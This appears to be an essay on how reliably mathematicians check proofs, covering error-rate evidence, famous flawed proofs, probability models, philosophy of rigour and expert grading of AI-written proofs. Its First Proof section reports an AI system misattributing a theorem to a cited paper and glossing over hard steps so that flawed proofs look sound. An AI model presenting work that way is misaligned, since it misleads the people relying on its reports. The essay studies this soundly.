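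People also often repeat the claim that half of all published proofs are flawed. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite it in their argument about methods and details. It goes back at least to 1972, when Philip Davis attributed it to a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who had said it "somewhat in jest", as Greiffenhagen notes. The figure is not a measurement. Maurice Lecat's 1935 book lists 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but it can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many papers he would have had to read to find them all.

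Counting published corrections misses most errors, though it seems more objective. Lamport found one paper that measured how often journals print corrections, and its author, Joseph Grcar, said that few errors are reported this way. Castillo-Ramirez says that many known mistakes never get written down. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a 2007 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain accused some good journals of ignoring reports of serious errors or obstructing corrections. A journal that prints many corrections may therefore be more honest than its competitors rather than less reliable.

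Retractions are even harder to interpret, because a count would mix honest errors with misconduct and leave out papers whose errors the authors had corrected or nobody had noticed. The cases in Retraction Watch's *Math has publication fraud, too* and *Math journal retracts entire issue following peer-review problems* include a paper retracted for a gap in the proof, a preprint that its author withdrew after 24 years because of a "crucial mistake", and an entire issue retracted over problems with peer review.

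Formalisation, which means translating mathematics into a language that a proof assistant can check, reveals a different kind of error. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main theorems of 50 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020, then had AI models compare the translations with the papers. In seven papers, the comparison showed that the printed theorem was false because it left out an assumption.

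Almost all these slips were trivial. One theorem bounds a positive quantity above by some multiple of log ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because log 1 is 0, but any specialist would realise that the authors meant ℓ to be at least 2. Referees may well have noticed such slips and not cared. By 2 October 2026, people using AI systems had produced formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, with the assumptions restored, so at least those 40 are true.

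Those results can't show how many of the published proofs were sound, because a formal proof may take a different route from the one in the paper. Browning and colleagues also chose mostly theorems that were easy to state in Lean. They covered 20 of the 50 number theory papers, for example, but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations, a field where they found that authors often leave conventions unstated.

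AI models can now search for errors in far more papers than any human reviewer can. For MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, Tim Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv and look for counterexamples. Their pipeline then verified each counterexample and classified the error. The table gives the results from Gehrunger's blog post *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

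| Most serious problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks the improvement probably came from authors checking their papers with AI before posting them. He adds that some of the later papers were partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in such arguments. The 1.5 per cent is only two papers, so the size of the fall in major errors is uncertain.

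The 6 per cent figure for these unrefereed papers is lower than the rate of serious errors in the refereed papers Bergman read, but it is probably an underestimate, unless many of the reported counterexamples were themselves wrong. The model looked only for counterexamples to the main theorems. It would have missed a broken proof of a true theorem, and most of the errors Lamport counted were in proofs whose results Bergman had not reported as false. It would also have missed a false theorem whose counterexamples are hard to find.

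A larger AI scan is less useful. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports error rates from 3.6 per cent in geometric topology to 13.6 per cent in a category for history and general articles, but gives the rate for category theory as both 6.1 per cent and zero. He also lists seven papers by Euler as containing errors, but in four of these his system classed both Euler and the model as wrong.

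The better evidence suggests that small errors are common in research papers and that serious ones are not rare. It doesn't support a precise error rate for mathematics as a whole, let alone one for referees. Calculating the referees' rate would require knowing how many faulty papers they had rejected or sent back for repair.

### Four famous proofs

We can't estimate the missing rate from famous cases, because people remember them for being unusual and important papers get much more scrutiny than ordinary ones. Mathematicians tell stories about serious mistakes, especially those in top journals, and Greiffenhagen takes this as a sign that such mistakes are relatively rare. But errors in obscure papers make poor stories and may never be found. Famous cases can still show how checking by experts succeeds or fails.

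In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe coloured the rest of the map first, and if that country's neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he made both at once. Each swap is valid by itself, but together they can give two neighbouring countries the same colour.

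Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years, until Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which Kempe's method fails. A reader who checks Kempe's swaps one at a time will find nothing wrong. The theorem itself was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. That must also have made the error harder to find, because no one could have found a map that needed five colours.

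**Voevodsky's lemma.** In 1992–93 Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, wrote one of the papers on which his best-known work rested. He lectured on the subject in 1999–2000 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky realised only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

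In a 2014 essay, Voevodsky recalled that several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the mistake. A line-by-line check found it after experts had used the paper for years. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's referees describe much the same habits. The experience helped persuade Voevodsky to work on proof assistants.

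**Hales's Kepler proof.** In 1998 Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the proof as hundreds of pages of reasoning plus extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, and the journal published it in 2005.

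Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014 and published an account in 2017. They formalised a reworked version of the argument, so their success confirms the theorem more directly than it confirms the original manuscript. The referees' confidence in the result was justified. They also knew the limits of their checking, which most referee reports don't convey. There was too much material for even a dozen experts to check completely.

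**Mochizuki and the abc conjecture.** The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof in 2012, in papers full of concepts he had invented and few others understood. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that a crucial step had a gap that could not be repaired, while Mochizuki maintained that they had misunderstood his theory. In 2021 the papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal of which he is chief editor.

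In Selden and Selden's experience, two mathematicians who go through a disputed proof together typically either repair it or agree on a mistake. Neither happened here, and publication did not settle the dispute. When Greiffenhagen wrote about it, some mathematicians believed the proof, others thought it was flawed, and many were suspending judgement. One reason is that few people could use the theory in their own work, so this test, on which mathematicians normally rely, had hardly begun.

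## Why does mathematics hold up when its checkers err?

Suppose each step of a 500-step proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unnoticed error. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo note in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) that, at this error rate, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Mathematicians also build proofs on earlier proofs. If a theorem depends on ten separate 500-step proofs, the chance that all ten are sound is less than 1 per cent.

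The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but it is not obviously too high. It would give a 400-step paper a 33 per cent chance of containing an error, and Lamport happened to count serious errors in a third of the papers that Bergman reviewed. Yet established theorems seldom turn out to be false, so the calculation must leave something out. Avigad observes that people who set out to formalise a theorem assume they can, unless they doubt the published proof. They sometimes find and fix minor errors and omissions along the way.

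### Giving each step a backup

But mathematicians often have more than one reason to believe a step. Suppose each of the 500 steps has two independent supports and fails only if both do. Then each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the chance that the whole proof is sound rises to about 99.95 per cent.

Two complete proofs of the same theorem help much less. Viteri and DeDeo give the chance that both fail as (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)², where each proof has k steps with error rate ε. For two 500-step proofs that is 15 per cent, because one error anywhere in a proof is enough to invalidate it. Dividing the proof into lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way, gives most of the benefit of backing up every step.

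| Arrangement | Chance of a complete, sound proof |
|---|---|
| One proof of 500 steps | 61% |
| Two independent proofs of 500 steps each | 85% |
| Ten lemmas, each with two independent 50-step proofs | 98% |
| 500 steps, each with two independent supports | 99.95% |

These figures depend heavily on the supports being independent. If the second support fails one time in ten when the first does, because both rest on the same misconception, the last figure falls from 99.95 to 95 per cent. If the second fails half the time when the first does, the figure falls to 78 per cent. Errors could easily be this correlated among mathematicians who have the same training and read the same plausible sentence.

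Dependence between steps of a proof has the opposite effect, because it concentrates errors in fewer proofs. At one error per thousand steps, a 500-step proof contains half an error on average. If errors always came in groups of five, perhaps because a few careless authors made most of them, only about 10 per cent of proofs would contain any.

The calculation also treats every error as fatal, though many are easy to repair. And it gives the chance that the proof is sound, which is lower than the chance that the theorem is true.

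### What a correct proof has to correspond to

The puzzle is hardest for people who hold what philosophers call the standard view. In Hamami's formulation, a proof is rigorous if and only if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Avigad, who defends the view, adds that a mathematician who judges an informal proof correct is in effect judging that a formal derivation exists, whether or not they think of it that way. But a derivation can run to thousands of steps, and if one of them is wrong, it is not a derivation. It is hard to see how a ten-page paper could be good evidence that one exists.

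Some philosophers conclude that informal proofs must work in some way other than by indicating formal derivations. Yehuda Rav argued that a proof usually doesn't include the reason one line follows from another, so readers have to work it out from what the terms mean. He thought a formal system could not capture this. Michael Detlefsen pointed out that mathematicians recognise proofs as rigorous although nobody has formalised them or made it obvious how to do so. Fenner Tanswell objected that people can formalise an informal proof in many ways, so it is unclear which derivation the proof is supposed to indicate.

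Avigad replies that if rigour had nothing to do with formalisation, it would be a mystery why people can formalise ordinary proofs whenever they try. He welcomes Tanswell's point, because a proof with many possible formal versions needs only one of them to work.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that mathematicians' arguments fit formal systems because logicians designed those systems to capture the arguments mathematicians were already making. They also argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal, while a correct proof of something trivial teaches them nothing.

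This is a good account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it is a weaker objection to using formalisation as a test of correctness. A thermometer is a good guide to temperature because engineers design it to track temperature.

DeDeo and Duede raise a different difficulty with the standard view. On what they call the thin reading, a proof is correct if there is some formal derivation of its theorem. That can't be right, because the four-colour theorem has a formal derivation, so Kempe's failed proof of it would count as correct. On the thick reading, the derivation has to correspond to that particular proof. For example, mathematicians who already trust a clumsy proof of a theorem can use a formal derivation to check an elegant new proof only if the derivation follows the new proof's reasoning. DeDeo and Duede argue that philosophers have mostly taken this correspondence for granted.

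None of these objections resolves the original puzzle. Even if formal derivations have nothing to do with correctness, an argument still fails if it contains a false step that nobody can repair, and the chance of such a step grows with the argument's length.

### Building proofs that survive mistakes

Avigad's own solution starts from the fact that a proof has parts and a plan. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives but can't say how often the letter "p" occurs. If judging a proof is more like describing motives than counting letters, people may be able to do it well.

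Mathematicians reduce what a reader has to check. They prove a lemma once and then use it without repeating the proof. They also reuse arguments that the reader already knows. For example, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Something very similar is true of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The two proofs are nearly the same, so a reader who knows the first can concentrate on the differences, such as how to measure the size of a remainder. But readers may check less carefully when an argument looks familiar. Voevodsky thought this was one reason nobody had noticed the mistake in his lemma.

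Avigad also thinks that a wrong proof should be as obviously wrong as possible. One advantage of stating lemmas generally, with as few assumptions as possible, is that it makes errors easier to spot. A general claim is more likely to be false than a narrower one, but it is also easier to test, particularly for a reader who knows many examples.

Suppose an argument in algebra uses the rule (ab)² = a²b², which holds for ordinary numbers. An expert will immediately think of operations for which order matters. For example, let a swap the first two of three cards, and let b swap the last two. Doing a twice and then b twice leaves the cards as they were, but doing a, b, a, b does not.

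Authors who generalise a lemma sometimes leave out an assumption it needs. According to Avigad, this is a common way for a proof to be slightly wrong, and it does little harm if the assumption holds wherever the author uses the lemma. Most of the seven false statements that Browning and colleagues found in the *Annals of Mathematics* were slips of this kind.

Finally, mathematicians like to have several ways to prove the same result. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo a prime, has more than 200 published proofs. Even within a single paper, an author may prove a lemma directly and mention that it also follows from someone else's theorem. Avigad calculates that if three independent approaches each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in 64.

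His evidence is the way mathematicians write, and he doesn't measure how much any of these habits reduces errors. Some well-known mistakes fit his account. When Voevodsky's lemma turned out to be false, a weaker one replaced it and all the applications still held, as one would hope in a modular proof. But checking each part separately would not have exposed the error in Kempe's proof.

Avigad writes in a 2026 chapter that mathematicians become confident in proofs by understanding them rather than by checking them formally. This depends on the reader's expertise, since students can feel they understand an invalid argument as well as a valid one.

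### A network instead of a chain

Viteri and DeDeo tried to explain how mathematicians can be nearly certain of a long proof when they know they make mistakes. They treat a proof as a network of claims, because most proofs use the same claim in several places. In their model, a conclusion can also support the premises used to prove it. For example, a proof from basic axioms that 1 + 1 = 2 gives people a reason to trust the axioms, because they were already sure of the sum. They call this abductive reasoning, as opposed to deductive reasoning from premises to conclusions.

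At any moment, the simulated reader believes each claim to be either true or false. The reader keeps returning to individual claims, and is more likely to believe a claim if they believe the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time the reader thinks it is true. At the start, the reader leans towards believing each claim, with a probability of 75 per cent in the main simulations.

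The strength β of a link between two claims corresponds to an error rate of 1/(1 + e²ᵝ). If β is 0, the reader is guessing and the error rate is 50 per cent. If β is about 2.3, the error rate is 1 per cent. Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to explain how the atoms in a magnet suddenly line up as it cools.

Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on networks from 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq, including those of Pythagoras' theorem and the four-colour theorem. They added four networks from human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In all of them, a few claims support a great many others. The Coq networks are much more detailed, with up to 174,597 claims, compared with 142 for Wiles's proof.

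As the error rate fell below roughly 10 per cent, the reader's belief in the final theorem jumped towards certainty. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it was above 99 per cent for most of the Coq proofs and 98.9 per cent for the four-colour theorem, which had a network of 12,407 claims. At the same error rate, a simple chain of that many claims would contain about 124 errors on average.

The jump happens because there are many routes through the network. Influence fades exponentially along any one route, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with distance. Once the growth makes up for the fading, a belief in one part of the network can affect every other part. This can't happen in a single chain, which has only one route. The effect is also weaker in Wiles's proof as written, where belief reached only 94 per cent, partly because he does not mention common lemmas every time he relies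 on them.

Disbelief can spread in the same way, but clusters of closely linked claims within the proofs help to contain it. A reader can therefore be confident in one part of a proof while still doubting another. Viteri and DeDeo also found that trusting conclusions too much can reduce certainty overall, because confidence in each claim then depends almost entirely on what follows from it, and even good axioms can't settle a doubt.

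The model explains confidence better than it explains reliability. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a logical error might produce the same jump, and say that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs. They also did not measure the beliefs of actual readers. A network of claims that support one another can be very convincing without being true. In their result for the *Ethics*, the simulated reader reached 91 per cent belief in a work of metaphysics whose conclusions philosophers still dispute.

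Backward support is good evidence only if people can test the conclusions in some other way. For example, they might calculate a few cases or find that a theorem contradicts a result they already trust. One reader is unlikely to do much of this testing, but hundreds of people using a theorem for their own purposes may.

### What other mathematicians contribute

The topologist William Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, wrote that people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but are quite good at detecting potential weaknesses. He thought mathematics was reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas. As a student he was suspicious of how freely people cited results without proof, but when he asked about one, somebody could explain it or tell him who could. He also discovered that some published theorems were generally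 known among specialists to be false, though someone who had only the journals would not know which ones.

Thurston's main example was Wiles's proof, which experts believed because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. He wrote in October 1993, before Wiles and Taylor had repaired the proof's flaw. The experts were right that the approach would work, but if the repair had failed, their confidence would have looked mistaken.

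Hanna and Larvor warn in *As Thurston Says* against drawing general conclusions from one famous mathematician's account, especially since equally distinguished colleagues describe mathematics differently. Thurston thought written proofs matched people's thinking more closely in algebra than in geometry. Still, Greiffenhagen's interviews with journal editors support his broader point that mathematicians' confidence doesn't depend on one person checking every line.

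In *Accepted proofs*, the number theorist Andrew Granville (2023) likewise argues that the plan of a proof may matter more than its details. If the plan is robust, experts can often repair a faulty step. He also says that people checking a proof are most satisfied when they can reproduce it, or something like it, in their own words. Doing so can give steps a second justification, because the reader may take a different route from the author's. But the reader may also correct an error without noticing it. Granville accepts that significant errors sometimes survive, and guesses that many more remain to be found.

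Computer scientists made a similar argument in 1979. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem, and that a social process determines whether mathematicians reach that confidence. They criticised the hope that long formal proofs could make people equally confident in software, because they thought proofs about programs went through no comparable process.

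However, many mathematicians may believe a proof that few have checked independently. De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, disagrees with philosophers who count how many mathematicians have checked a proof without asking who they are. Some may have trusted one another, and others may have learned the subject from the same people. By the earlier arithmetic, a few readers with different backgrounds could have a better chance of catching an error than many readers who are likely to miss the same one.

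### Justified but wrong

When experts check a faulty proof carefully and accept it, either they are unjustified in believing it or they are justified even though it is not a proof. De Toffoli takes the second position, which philosophers call fallibilism. She introduces the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts, who have checked its parts and accepted it. It must meet the standards of its mathematical community, and other trained people must be able to follow it. Some simil-proofs are proofs, and others contain serious mistakes.

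One of De Toffoli's examples is a lemma about surfaces that Max Dehn published in 1910. Other mathematicians used it to prove many results before Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the argument in 1929. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. In De Toffoli's view, Dehn was justified in believing the lemma before 1929, unlike someone who announces a careless argument without showing it to anybody. She holds that to be justified, a mathematician must be able to present the argument, answer challenges and give up a step they can't defend.

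Fallibilism raises the question of why mathematicians insist on proof. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) discusses the objection that proofs may be no more reliable than other methods, and possibly less, when fallible people use them. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, for instance, uses random choices. A number that isn't prime has at most one chance in four of passing a round, and so less than one chance in a million of passing ten independent rounds. Ten rounds are therefore far more reliable than a 500-step proof, at 61 per cent.

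De Toffoli argues, in effect, that mathematics needs more than reliability. She imagines a mathematician, Gianna, whose hunches are nearly always right but who can't explain them. When Gianna makes a mistake, nobody can find it by examining her reasoning. A proof gives other people something to inspect, so they can correct errors that its author missed. The example is stronger against intuition than against computation, because a prime test, unlike a hunch, is something anyone can repeat with new random numbers.

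De Toffoli keeps the standard view's requirement, since she defines a genuine proof as a correct deductive argument and accepts that people could formalise it. Her account is about what people can reasonably believe when they can't be sure they have a genuine proof. It does not include an estimate of how often simil-proofs are wrong. It also gives less reassurance about an argument that nobody has challenged, because the process that finds mistakes has not yet begun.

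### One reader and a new proof

Someone who reads a new proof alone lacks most of these safeguards. If nobody has used the theorem, nobody could have derived something absurd from it. If there is no other proof, the reader has nothing to compare this one with. An outsider also doesn't hear the specialist gossip that warned Thurston about false theorems. When the author is unavailable or can't explain a step, the reader has to decide alone whether the step is wrong or they just don't know enough to follow it.

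If the author has divided a proof into clear lemmas, the reader can test each one on examples, look for counterexamples and try to prove it another way. But someone reading about an unfamiliar theory may not know any useful examples. Readers of Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture had this problem, and it persisted even though he was available to answer questions.

A good plan is reassuring partly because a human author normally has the idea first and then works out the details. The author may also have tested the result thoroughly before anyone else saw it. Thurston says that after proving his geometrization theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces, he put a lot more effort into looking for difficulties and comparing the result with independent information. Readers can't assume that an equally well-organised AI-written proof has a similar history.

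A proof also does not have to follow an idea that people would recognise. DeDeo and Duede mention valid formal proofs by the AI system AlphaProof that there is no largest prime. At least on the surface, these do not follow the steps a person might take. A proof assistant doesn't need a plan to check such an argument, but a human reader would have little to go on except the individual steps.

A second reading of a proof by the same person is a poor backup. If it misses half the errors that the first reading missed, the chance that a 500-step proof is free of unnoticed errors rises from 61 to 78 per cent. To get close to 99.95 per cent, the reader would need a second way of checking each step that almost never failed on the same steps as the first.

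## How reliably do people check proofs written by AI?

Since 2025, researchers have recruited experts to grade thousands of AI-written proofs to measure how well AI systems write them. In several projects, two people graded some of the same proofs. These projects have produced far more data on checking than the classroom experiments did, but the researchers were testing the AI systems, not the graders, and did not plant errors. Their data show directly how often graders agree, but working out how often graders are right takes some care.

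### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for 1,010 competition problems, most at high-school level. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks, each averaging about 15 a day. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, the proof and any official solution, but not which model had written the proof. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason, but could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. They marked 43 per cent of the proofs correct.

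Two judges graded about 10 per cent of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4 per cent of these. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that in most cases one judge had overlooked an error. In Inglis and colleagues' study, by contrast, most mathematicians who had accepted the calculus argument stood by it after seeing an objection. The olympiad judges worked from written guidelines on how much a proof could omit, and the organisers had revised these after a pilot with about 300 proofs. The guidelines probably prevented many disputes about standards.

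Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate, 0.904, to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge has the same probability p of being wrong about any proof, and the judges make mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, which has probability p². Solving (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 gives p = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

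The judges' mistakes may not be independent, because a flaw that one olympiad contestant overlooks may also be easy for another to overlook. If the mistakes were independent, both judges would be wrong about only one proof in 400, and nearly every mistake would show up as a disagreement. Suppose instead that 50 proofs in every 1,000 contain a flaw that every judge misses. Both judges wrongly accept all 50. To produce the observed 96 disagreements, they must disagree about 96 of the other 950, so each judge is also wrong about roughly 51 of those.

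| Per 1,000 proofs | Independent mistakes | 50 flaws that every judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| The judges agree | 904 | 904 |
| Both judges are wrong | 3 | 53 |
| Mistakes by each judge | 51 | 101 |

The agreement rate is the same in both columns, but the error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The figure of 50 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But two people who disagree about 9.6 per cent of proofs must be wrong at least 4.8 per cent of the time on average, so the published estimate is close to the lowest error rate consistent with the data.

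An error rate calculated over all proofs also understates how often judges miss flaws, because some of the proofs have no flaws to miss. If 57 per cent of the proofs were flawed and every disagreement came from a missed flaw, the judges missed a flaw in at least 8 per cent of the flawed proofs.

After several hundred proofs, the organisers began showing judges a list of possible problems in each proof, written by the AI model o4-mini. Judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors, but two judges who rely on the same list may both miss a flaw that isn't on it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the judges' verdicts did not match o4-mini's significantly more often after the change, which is some evidence against a large effect.

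### Finer scales and harder mathematics

Graders have more room to disagree when they mark a proof out of seven than when they only judge it correct or incorrect. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts with competition experience mark 435 AI solutions to olympiad and university competition problems, using a marking scheme for each problem. More than one expert marked 41 per cent of the solutions, and on these solutions their marks differed by at most one point 87.5 per cent of the time.

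Agreement was lower on research mathematics. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write questions in their own fields and then grade AI systems' answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). Several people graded the answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2 per cent of pairs and within one point in 89.6 per cent.

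Schmitt and colleagues describe this agreement to within one point as high, but two people who chose grades at random on a four-point scale would achieve it 62.5 per cent of the time. One point can also be the difference between a complete solution and an incomplete one, and a checker has to tell the two apart.

The graders agreed much more often about whether the final result was correct (93.7 per cent) than about whether the answer contained faulty logic (66.7 per cent). Some disagreements arose because an AI system cited a real, applicable theorem that the second grader had not heard of, and the second grader marked the solution wrong. Schmitt and colleagues expect the question's author to make this mistake less often. This is rare direct evidence that mathematicians without the right specialist knowledge wrongly reject valid arguments.

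In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians, most with doctorates, grade 600 AI answers to university textbook problems with the help of a reference solution. A second mathematician independently graded 180 of the answers and agreed with the first on whether to accept 89.4 per cent of them. Two graders who both reject a proof can still have different reasons.

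When both graders rejected an answer, they also had to identify the first step with a serious error. They chose the same step only 52.8 per cent of the time, and were within one step of each other 76.9 per cent of the time. When graders name different steps, at least one of them has missed an earlier error or objected to a sound step, although some who chose adjacent steps may only have disagreed about where one step ends and the next begins. A grader who misses the first error but finds a later one still gives the right verdict, but would have accepted the proof if it had contained only the first error. The caption of the results table still includes an instruction for filling in the table, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

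The graders in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had more time. Forty-eight experts, all with at least doctoral-level coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 AI proofs from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. That is about 45 minutes per proof, or half as long per reading if two people read each one. Greiffenhagen's referees spent eight to ten hours on an average research paper, which is much longer than one of these proofs.

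### First Proof's second batch

The closest thing to journal refereeing of AI proofs took place in June 2026. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. The fields ranged from computability theory to metric geometry, and each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the four AI systems themselves so that nobody could help the systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were programs built by university teams that call commercial models many times while working on a problem. One system had no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

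The organisers recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem, from names that the problems' authors had suggested. The referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution, which carried an animal's name instead of the AI system's. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then gave each solution one of four verdicts.

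| Verdict | What it means | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors are easy to correct, or the mathematics is right but the writing or citations are poor | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the problem, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the fix without checking it. In earlier studies, mathematicians had to decide for themselves how serious a gap was.

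The editors' summaries describe only two solutions on which referees disagreed about the verdict. In computability theory, one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions to its wording, but both thought the mathematics was correct. The more serious disagreement was over a solution in tropical geometry, which relied on a statement it presented as known. Of the two papers it cited for the statement, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They agreed that the solution had a gap but debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it, and the editors rejected it.

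This is impressive agreement for research mathematics, though the conditions made it easier. The referees were specialists working in the same place, and in their reports they compared the AI solutions with the human one and with each other. Knowing how a problem can be solved helps a referee see where the difficulty must lie, but a journal referee checking a new theorem usually has no second proof to consult. If every referee of a solution missed a flaw, the reports wouldn't show it.

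Many of the rejected solutions explained the easy mathematics in detail but were vague about the hard parts. In another solution to the tropical geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

Sometimes the hard step was hidden in a citation. One problem was to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the inequality, attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the result in a few lines. The proposition doesn't state that theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

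In a more subtle case, the problem was to decide whether an equation for heat flow with random noise has at most one statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof required a property to hold from every starting state, a requirement labelled the "key point" in the proof. But the theorem it cited guarantees the property only for almost every starting state, and the problem is difficult because of that gap. The editors comment that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. One of the university systems solved the problem correctly by a different method from the human proof, and all three referees judged its solution essentially flawless.

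ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117 in total, and checking each solution took the time of two or three specialists. First Proof planned a third batch for August to October 2026, with a similar process.

### Losing the usual warning signs

The way a proof is written normally helps readers judge whether it is right. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, and its arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

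Referees like those Greiffenhagen interviewed use careless writing and the author's reputation to decide where to read closely. Both are poor guides to an AI system's proofs. The system can write a false step as smoothly as a true one, and it can solve one research problem flawlessly and then invent a theorem for the next.

First Proof's referees found bad emphasis in AI proofs, which seems to contradict Tao, but they found it in correct proofs too. All four solutions to a topology problem were correct, yet they all explained standard facts at unnecessary length and left out some less standard arguments. Another solution was correct in its technical details, but one referee thought its overview of the strategy was misleading at best. If a human had written the proof, a false overview would be a good reason to suspect that the author didn't understand the argument.

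Poor explanations make even a correct proof harder to check. Three referees accepted one system's solution to a problem about lattices, but one of them complained that its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". One solution was also harder to check because it listed the right papers at the end but did not cite them in the text, where it called some of their recent results standard.

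Some of this may reflect a general difference in how AI systems build proofs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had already established at each point. The models' proofs averaged between 375 and 702 words, while those in a standard English translation of Euclid averaged 314. Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40 per cent of the models' references, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. The models tended to argue from basic facts where Euclid would cite a theorem he had already derived from them.

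A reader of such a proof has more steps to check and fewer familiar results to help them follow it. Each step may be easier to check, though, and Li and colleagues did not test whether people check these proofs less accurately.

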